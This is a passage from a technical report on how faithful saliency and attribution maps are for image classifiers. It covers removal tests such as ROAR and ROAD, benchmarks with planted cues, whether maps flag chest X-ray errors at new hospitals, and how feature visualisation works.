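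Like DiffROAR, ROAR tests a newly trained network rather than the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that ROAR is still informative, citing a test on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carry information. They used the worst possible ranking, which removes the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone, correctly showing that the ranking was bad.

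The argument is weaker when the data contain duplicate evidence. Suppose a network recognises wolves only by snow, although their muzzles would identify them just as well. A faithful map marks the snow, ROAR removes it from every photograph, and the new network learns to use muzzles. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last duplicate is removed. But a faithful map of this network need not rank the muzzle next, so the drop may come very late. ROAR is better suited to testing whether a ranking finds pixels informative about the class than to testing which pixels a particular network uses.

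### ROAD and the shape of the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. For example, a network may be trained to classify pictures by whether an object is on the left or right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR paints the object grey. The retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy does not fall and the good map gets a bad score.

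To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any of the remaining pixels. For one method, it classified CIFAR-10 images with almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network that had the full images. They separate the sources of information with an identity. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

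The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test ought to measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the masked image. If the gap left by the removed pixels is plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and the result includes everything the mask reveals about the class.

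Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gap hard to find. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours add up to 440 and the diagonal ones to 420, ROAD sets the missing pixel to 440/6 + 420/12 = 108.3. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averages.

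Filling in the removed pixels by interpolation made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the pixels each method rated most important first, and again by removing the least important first. With a constant colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so they did not agree. For example, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in one ranking and the best in the other. With interpolation, the correlation rose to 0.61.

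Retraining also changed the rankings much less. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network, which avoids ROAR's main conceptual problem. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

However, two tests can agree and both be wrong. ROAD fills in removed pixels by interpolation, which in a snowfield produces more white, so some of the evidence survives. Like ROAR, it also favours smooth maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the average ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

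### Dropping patches inside a transformer

A vision transformer does not need replacement pixels, because it can run on an incomplete set of patches. Attention masking has much the same effect. It sets the attention to a removed patch to zero and rescales the rest. In the earlier attention rollout example, the class token gave 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.6 to the snow and 0.2 to the dog. Masking the snow and rescaling the rest changes this to 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for the dog, so the class token receives nothing from the snow patch or from any replacement for it.

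Jain and colleagues dropped image patches from the input to a small vision transformer and found few of the faults they had seen in the ResNet. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes when half of each image was missing. Its prediction for an image usually stayed the same even when large parts were removed, and when it changed, the new class tended to be related to the old one. Dropping patches also distinguished between explanations. Removing the regions that LIME marked for this transformer changed its predictions fastest, followed by those marked for a second transformer of the same design. Removing random regions or those marked for the ResNet had little effect.

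They also retrained both networks on images with half the patches missing. Retraining changed the ResNet's behaviour greatly but the transformer's very little, so it seems unnecessary for transformers. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) makes the same case for dropping patches, with examples that transformers classify correctly and a ResNet-50 with masked pixels gets wrong. Dropping patches does not work for convolutional networks. The remaining patches also keep their positions, so the input still contains the outline of the gap.

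### A comparison on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared ways of removing patches on a medical task. Their transformer sorts three-dimensional MRI scans of a breast into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They trained it on 792 scans, validated it on 114 and tested it on 116, of which it classified 57% correctly.

One study tested seven attribution methods. Five produce maps that depend on the class: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, gradient-weighted attention rollout, GMAR and Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by the gradients of a class. The other two, plain attention rollout and the attention weights of the last layer, do not depend on the class. For each map, the researchers removed 5% of the patches at a time and computed the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. To remove patches, they either used attention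 masking or replaced the patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright one or the lowest intensity in the scan.

| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking | Attention masking, map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
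| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 | 0.421 |

Under black masking, Grad-CAM barely beat a random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Under attention masking it did clearly better, with an area of 0.336 against 0.512 for the random order. Grad-CAM's area was nearly the same under both kinds of masking, but the random order's was lower under black masking because black patches damaged the prediction wherever they fell. Jain and colleagues found the same effect in the ResNet.

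Poolpol and colleagues conclude that attention masking is the more reliable choice. Their argument from principle is good, but their results support it less strongly than they might seem to. Their "black" was far darker than anything in the scans, and using each scan's lowest intensity, an ordinary value, separated Grad-CAM from random almost as well as attention masking did. They also stress that rankings depend on the replacement, yet Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout took the top two places every time. Only the order of those two changed, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty in either result. GMAR's result is hard to interpret because the paper gives its area with attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

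The last column comes from a second comparison, in which Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes so that they could be compared fairly with attention rollout and last-layer attention. Grad-CAM's area rose to 0.475, which cut its lead over random from 0.176 to 0.037. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413, so both beat it. Poolpol and colleagues infer that some of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from being given the class. This is plausible, but the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of dropping negative ones, which may explain part of the change.

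A saliency method can fairly use knowledge of the class if the aim is to explain why the network chose that class. But a good deletion score does not show that the resulting map explains the choice. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion tests do not measure whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one.

The classifier's low accuracy matters less than it may appear because, as Poolpol and colleagues argue, an explanation should reflect what a network computes even when its answers are wrong. They accept that the ranking of methods may differ for stronger networks. The study covers only one task, one network and 116 test scans, so it is better evidence about the tests than about which method to use.

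### Whether the measures agree

Removal tests should rank saliency methods similarly from image to image if they measure one underlying property. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) measures how well the rankings from different images agree, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. An average over thousands of images may still be stable, but the best method on average may not be the best for a given image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adds that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid measure.

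*DocXEval* (2026) compared measures of faithfulness on models that process documents and found only partial agreement. Five measures, including AOPC (the average fall in the model's score as features are removed in order of importance), ranked explanation methods in much the same order. A sixth correlated moderately with those five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the rest. These two also showed no statistically significant differences between the explanation methods, so they may have been too noisy. The agreement among the five is encouraging, but measures that all remove features can share the same faults.

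Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepFaith* that the conflict between measures could disappear in principle. They write ten measures, including deletion, insertion and infidelity, in a common notation and prove that a single ideal map would be best on all of them. The proof assumes that such a map exists, which means that each region can be given one number so that, for any two sets of regions, the set with the larger total also has the larger effect when removed.

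The photograph with two banks of snow shows why this can fail. Hiding the left bank lowers the probability of "wolf" by 0.01, hiding the right one lowers it by 0.02, and hiding both lowers it by 0.85. Suppose that hiding the muzzle lowers it by 0.05, and hiding the muzzle and the left bank together lowers it by 0.06. A saliency map must then give the muzzle a higher number than the right bank. Adding the left bank's number to each keeps that order, so the muzzle and left bank have a higher total than the two banks. But hiding the two banks lowers the probability far more, so no choice of numbers can rank both the single regions and the pairs correctly.

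Two versions of the deletion test can also favour different maps for the same photograph. If the test scores maps after one removal, the map that ranks the muzzle first does best, because removing it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90. If the test scores them after two removals, the map that ranks the two banks highest does best, because removing both lowers the probability to 0.10.

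## Whether attribution maps reveal planted faults and real errors

Different removal tests often rank different maps as best. If researchers plant a fault in the training data or the network, they know at least part of what a correct map should show and can check whether the maps show it.

Whether a map is useful for finding faults depends on what its user assumes it can show. The weakest assumption is that the map depends on the network's weights, which the randomisation tests check. A stronger one is that the map shows when the network uses a cue the user already suspects, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray. The strongest is that the map reveals errors nobody has thought of. Hospitals that show maps to doctors as a safeguard rely on this last assumption, which has the least evidence.

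### Cues that a network has to use

Suppose a cancer centre stamps the date on its X-rays, and most of its patients have cancer. A network trained on these X-rays and unstamped ones from a general hospital might learn to use the stamp to predict cancer. It might instead learn to recognise tumours and ignore the stamp, so a map that doesn't highlight the stamp could be correct.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make the original labels unreliable to ensure that an accurate network uses a planted cue. They keep each label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and then add a cue that matches the new label. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.5, the new label is independent of the original picture, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the cue.

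They applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species, with a ResNet-34 network and five cues: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise and a watermark. For each map they measured the share of attribution in the region $F$ where the cue can appear:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. The region covers every place where the cue could be, because a network can also use the cue's absence. If only one species' photos have watermarks, a corner without a watermark is evidence for the other species.

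Of 100 networks trained with $r = 0.5$, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all the attribution in their maps should fall in $F$. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. They were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's share of the credit using the Shapley value, an averaging rule from economics. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A map with no information would place 40% there. The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, can cover a watermark but cannot add one to a picture without one.

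This measure is stricter than necessary for judging whether a person could spot a stamp on the map. If the region covers 5% of the image and gets 40% of the attribution, its pixels are on average about 13 times as bright as the rest, and most people would notice them. However, a network must have relied more on the cue as its accuracy rose during training, and only SHAP's maps of watermarks clearly showed this increase. Making the cues more visible didn't consistently help the other methods either.

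Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$, so that the original picture became useful again. If $r$ is 0.8 and the network is always right, the cue alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Added to the rest of the picture, it raises accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1, a gain of at least 0.2. The Shapley rule averages these gains, so the cue gets at least 70% of the credit (0.35 out of 0.5). In general, its share is at least $1.5 - r$. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but it showed no such trend for the other cues.

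An earlier benchmark by Yang and Kim, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), avoids the need for an exact answer by comparing two networks. Yang and Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes, then trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. A good map should attribute more to the object in the first network than in the second. Zhou and colleagues object to another of the benchmark's assumptions, that an object which always appears with a scene should get high attribution in the scene network, because that network could ignore the object and use only the scene.

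They recommend that, before anyone relies on maps to find unwanted cues, developers train a network that has to use a known cue and check that their chosen method highlights it. This is sensible, but passing the test with a watermark gives little reassurance that the method would reveal a network's reliance on blur.

### Synthetic birds with removable parts

While a planted cue tests whether a map finds one feature, *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests whether maps rank several features correctly. Its dataset contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can redraw any bird without one of these parts.

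When the deletion test blacks out pixels, it gives the network an image unlike those it was trained on. A bird without a beak would pose the same problem for most networks. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by removing random parts from the birds in half of the training images and counting every species that matches the remaining parts as a correct answer. Because these networks are trained on birds with missing parts, a fall in the class score is less likely to occur just because the image is unusual.

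For each test image they remove one part at a time and record how far the class score falls. They compare the order of these falls with the order of the parts in the map:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar\rho$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation. A score of 0.5 means that the map's order has no relation to the measured one. Another test checks whether maps change correctly with the class. It picks two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird, makes a map for each species, and checks which pair gets more credit. Guessing would again score 0.5.

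| Method | Correctness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer | Class test: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method and found that all of them were weak on correctness. The highest correctness score in their table, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58, while Grad-CAM's 0.55 on the ResNet corresponds to only 0.10. Results on one network also don't reliably predict results on another. Grad-CAM did well on the class test with VGG16 but no better than guessing with the transformer.

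Maps were better at identifying a set of important parts than at ranking them. When the researchers kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, the network gave the same answer for 86% to 94% of images, depending on the network. Some of the poor rankings may come from redundancy, as with the two banks of snow. Four parts may identify a species as well as five do, in which case the order of the small score changes would mean little. Hesse and colleagues suggest that an attribution map may be too simple a description of the network.

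The overall scores can be misleading. LIME gets about 0.3 out of 1 because its maps only mark regions as important or not, so it scores zero on both tests that need a ranking. It still does well at finding the important parts. The bird images are also much simpler than real photographs, so a method that scores well on them may not do as well on photographs.

### Wrong backgrounds, wrong labels and broken weights

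In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several faults that could occur by accident. In one experiment, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy. They used structural similarity to compare maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background.

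Against the first ideal map, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored below 0.08. Against the second, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The second comparison is weaker evidence than these scores suggest, because it weights the ideal map by the method's own map of an empty background. A method can therefore score well because its map is compared with something partly derived from its own output. VarGrad scored 0.075 on the first comparison and 0.98 on the second.

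Zhou and colleagues object that the ideal map may itself be wrong. They found that a network trained on this dataset could achieve high accuracy using only the animals, only the backgrounds or both. The 97% accuracy shows that a background is enough for the network, but the network may still use the animal, so a map that marks both could be faithful. Cutting the animal out of the picture doesn't solve this, because the hole is still shaped like a dog.

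Adebayo and colleagues next flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared the resulting network's maps of mislabelled images with maps of the same images from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps were unlikely to help anyone find mislabelled images. But the maps may have been similar because the network had not learned most of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on its own training labels was 93.2%. If it got all the correctly labelled images right, it had learned only about a third of the wrong labels and still gave the true class for the rest. A faithful method should then produce similar maps.

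Maps from guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP barely changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, as in the earlier randomisation tests. In the same study, networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet were given pictures of clothing. Their gradient maps looked fairly similar to those from a network trained on clothing, with structural similarities of 0.57 to 0.70, but the rank correlations were almost exactly zero. Someone inspecting the maps by eye could easily miss that the network was trained for a different task.

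The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, the network's answers and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. These were the median ratings for a normal network and for one that had learned to use backgrounds:

| Map | Normal network | Network that uses backgrounds |
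|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps seem to have made participants more suspicious of the faulty network, though some still recommended it. Integrated Gradients did not help. Participants firmly rejected networks trained on random labels and networks with a randomised top layer, but mostly because the answers were visibly wrong. Judging a dog-breed classifier by its answers is reasonable, but this would not work for users who cannot tell whether an answer is right.

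### Cues that the user does not expect

A tester who knows about a cue can choose pictures that contain it and look at the right spot. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated what happens when the tester doesn't know about the cue. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of each of three datasets: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays, and dog photographs.

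The researchers checked that the networks used the cues by adding each cue to images from other classes. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did. These switches are direct evidence that a cue can change a network's answer, but they don't show that the network uses nothing else.

For a tagged image, the ideal map of a faulty network marks only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity between this ideal map and the maps of faulty and normal networks. The normal network's maps should score much lower, because that network doesn't use the tag.

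| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, normal | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gaps between the normal and faulty networks were small, especially for dogs, where the normal network's gradient maps were closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the network uses it. All the methods did badly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

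Guided backpropagation scored best on faulty networks, although it fails the weight randomisation test. A printed tag has sharp edges, so a method that traces edges will mark the tag whether or not the network uses it. Highlighting a known cue is therefore poor evidence that a map is accurate, unless the method produces a different map for a network that ignores the cue.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the maps do not reveal the fault. This is clear for guided backpropagation, whose maps of hands had a similarity of 0.75. The other three methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, so their maps did differ. But gradient maps are noisy, and maps from two normal networks might differ as much. A user who doesn't know what to look for couldn't tell which differences matter.

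In a study with 200 people, Adebayo and colleagues told half the groups about possible cues. The median rating of the faulty network was 4 out of 5 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people knew about the cues. So the maps lowered confidence, but not enough for people to reject the network. Only the group that knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images, so the user must already suspect a particular cue.

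An auditor's task is easier with normal networks for comparison. In *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), Denain and Steinhardt tested whether five methods could distinguish anomalous networks from normal ones. All five detected every network trained on ImageNet pictures redrawn in artistic styles, and most detected adversarially trained networks. None detected any network trained on photographs with blurred faces or trained with some data missing.

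Results for planted cues depended on the method. Integrated Gradients detected every network that relied on a spurious cue but only 17% of those with a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a network give a chosen answer. Caricatures, which are synthetic images that exaggerate what a network responds to in a photograph, detected all the backdoored networks but only a quarter of those with spurious cues. An auditor who doesn't know which fault to expect would therefore need several methods, and could still miss subtle faults. Some of these misses may be harmless, since a network trained on blurred faces may behave almost like a normal one. (Researchers also use planted triggers to test methods that search for such patterns.)

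### Errors at a new hospital

When researchers plant a fault, they know what a map should reveal, but users also need to know whether maps reveal errors that arise on their own. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) reports the largest such test described here. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

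Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed one finding, such as an enlarged heart. A network flags a finding when the finding's score exceeds a threshold chosen on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and site, so there were many errors that a map could reveal.

The maps often pointed to the wrong place. On 520 findings from Stanford that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for single points marked by radiologists. The DenseNet's rate ranged from 96% for enlarged hearts at NIH to 5% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. As with other overlap scores, though, a low hit rate doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful.

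For the main test, Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number, its anatomical enrichment. They outlined the chest region $R$ on each X-ray and calculated

$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside } R}{\text{share of the image covered by } R}$$

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map that spreads attribution evenly has an $E$ of 1. Dividing by the area corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

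They set out three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. Maps of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Maps of wrong flags are less concentrated on the chest than maps of correct ones.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's confidence helps to detect errors at new hospitals.

The DenseNet results supported the first hypothesis when the researchers looked at each finding separately. Enrichment fell for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. The transformer's enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others. A hospital could use such changes to detect that its X-rays differ from the training data, but the changes don't show whether the network has become less reliable.

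For the other two hypotheses, the researchers compared how well enrichment and the margin separate correct flags from wrong ones. The margin is how far the network's score is above the threshold. They measured separation by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a detector that already uses the margin and the agreement between the network's outputs for an image and its mirror image. They fitted this detector on NIH data.

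| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to guessing everywhere except for the DenseNet in Hanoi, and the margin did better in every row. Adding enrichment to the margin improved results by at most 0.005 as measured, and no 95% confidence interval extended above 0.011. The margin is only a modest guide, but it is useful. In Hanoi, keeping the half of the DenseNet's flags with the largest margins cut the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50.3%.

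The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness reversed. At NIH, the DenseNet's predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to count concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right. Enrichment from LIME and SHAP moved in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM. Refitting the detector on Hanoi data corrected the sign of this relation, but the gain was still small and uncertain (0.009, interval −0.008 to 0.024).

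Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of findings explains much of the reversal. At NIH, the DenseNet's maps had a median enrichment of 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.44 for infiltration, a kind of haziness in the lung. If 80% of the enlarged-heart flags were wrong at one hospital and 20% at another, while half of the infiltration flags were wrong at both, high enrichment would go with errors at the first hospital and with correct answers at the second. This would happen even if enrichment couldn't separate correct flags from wrong ones within either finding. Consistent with this explanation, the DenseNet's enrichment beat guessing within single findings in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, compared with 14 for the margin.

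These Grad-CAM maps passed the weight test. After the researchers randomised the last layer, the new maps' average rank correlation with the originals was 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but they were almost no help in spotting wrong flags. This is not very surprising, because a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence for the finding, usually in the chest. For the DenseNet, the class activation map is the class score without its bias, spread over the image, so it is not an independent check on that score.

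The DenseNet's missed findings had more concentrated maps than its correct negatives at all three sites, so enrichment did carry information about misses, but in the opposite direction from what a user might expect. Most of the missed findings fell just below the threshold, and the margin already identified them better than enrichment did. Refitting the detector with local labels produced gains of 0.024 to 0.052 for missed findings at the two new sites, except for the transformer in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues argue that a hospital with labelled cases would do better to adjust its thresholds. At Stanford, the DenseNet detected less than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs with its NIH threshold, although it still ranked these X-rays fairly well.

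Maps might still reveal errors in ways the study didn't test. Enrichment is a coarse summary, since a map that marks the healthy lung can get the same value as one that marks the diseased lung. It is better suited to catching a network that uses a tag in the corner, and fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had a value below 1. No radiologists used the maps to judge the networks' answers, and a trained reader may notice things that a single number leaves out. The NIH labels also came from written reports, so some of the "wrong" flags there were probably right. A finer summary or an expert reader might do better, but would have to improve on the class score, which every classifier already outputs.

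## How feature visualisation works and whether it reflects the processing of photographs

Even a faithful attribution map shows only where a classifier finds its evidence, not what that evidence is. Feature visualisation is meant to show what the evidence is by producing a synthetic image. People take the patterns in this image to be what the class unit responds to.

We could instead look for the photographs with the highest scores. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that such photographs are often ambiguous. If a unit responds strongly to a picture of a bird on a branch, either the bird or the branch could be the cause. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely occur alongside them. Anyone can confirm that something in a synthetic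 image causes a high score by running the network on it, but it is harder to show that the same thing causes high scores in photographs.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay fixed. Activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from random noise, computes how the activation $a$ of a chosen unit changes with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

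$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The user chooses the step size $\varepsilon$ and, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, a rule for when to stop. To visualise a class, the user usually sets $a$ to the class score. The derivatives are then the same as those a plain gradient map displays. Simonyan and colleagues described both feature visualisation and gradient maps in their 2013 paper.

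In the four-pixel classifier from the start of the report, the dog's weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0. A step of size 10 adds 15, 13, 21 and 0 to the pixels, which raises the dog's score by 83.5. If no pixel can exceed 255, the ascent ends with the first three pixels at 255 and a score of 1,252.7, compared with 437.9 for the original image. The fourth pixel keeps its random starting value because it has no effect on the score.

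As with attribution maps, the result depends on which output we choose. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the "hartebeest" class. Maximising its score is likely to also raise the score for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, so the finished image may not show what is specific to hartebeests. Maximising the probability avoids this, but the ascent can then raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores.

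### Why the plain version produces noise

On a real network, unrestricted ascent usually produces something like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image that a network classifies as a bell pepper, although no person would recognise one in it. If the ascent starts from a photograph of a school bus, a slight change can make the network classify it as an ostrich.

This happens partly because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every derivative had a size of 0.001 and stayed roughly constant, changing each number by 1 in the right direction would raise the score by about 150. Nothing in the procedure makes neighbouring pixels change together, so the changes look random. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) also links the fine patterns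 to networks' sensitivity to small, misleading changes, and says the patterns appear less often in adversarially trained networks.

The static is a valid result of the procedure, because it does make the network output the class. But real photographs contain no such static, so it reveals little about how the network recognises peppers in them. Researchers therefore restrict the search to images that are more like photographs. Each restriction rules out some inputs that the network responds to, and adds an assumption about what photographs look like.

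### Penalties, blurring and random transformations

The simplest restriction subtracts a penalty $R$ for unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours. In the four-pixel example with $\lambda = 0.01$, the best image has the values 75, 65, 105 and 0, so each pixel is proportional to its weight. The fourth pixel has a weight of zero and is black only because of the penalty, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the network associates dogs with darkness there. If we penalised squared differences between neighbouring pixels instead, the fourth pixel would become the average of its neighbours, and that value would also come from the penalty.

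Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels makes the image smoother, and so does blurring it slightly at every step. Fel and colleagues point out that both methods also suppress sharp edges, which the network may use. Blurring the gradient instead of the image can still let fine detail build up if many steps in a row add the same detail.

Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the computer shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount $\tau$, so that the ascent maximises an average:

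$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

Some static raises the score only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, so a small shift removes its effect. A patch of fur still raises the score after the shift. The method assumes that evidence for a class survives such changes. This is reasonable for animals, but the method would hide a network's reliance on a pattern that works only in one exact position.

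Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how a penalty mixes with the network's own preferences. The image that maximises $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is also the most probable image under the distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{a(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The first factor comes from the network, and the second is a rough model of natural images that the researcher supplies. Both shape the finished picture, and a reader cannot tell which one produced a given detail.

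Even with a perfect model of natural images, the most probable image could be unlike any typical one. For example, if every pixel were independent random noise around a medium grey, the most probable image would be plain grey, but in practice a plain grey image would never occur. A feature visualisation can be atypical in the same way.

### Fourier parameterisation and fixed magnitudes

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). The method in *Feature Visualization* adjusts these waves instead of the pixels. If $z$ lists the wave coefficients, $w$ is a fixed list of weights that are larger for low frequencies, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts waves back to pixels, the image is

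$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

Each step then changes broad patterns more than fine ones. If no weight is zero, the method can still reach any image, so here the assumption about photographs affects which patterns appear before the ascent stops.

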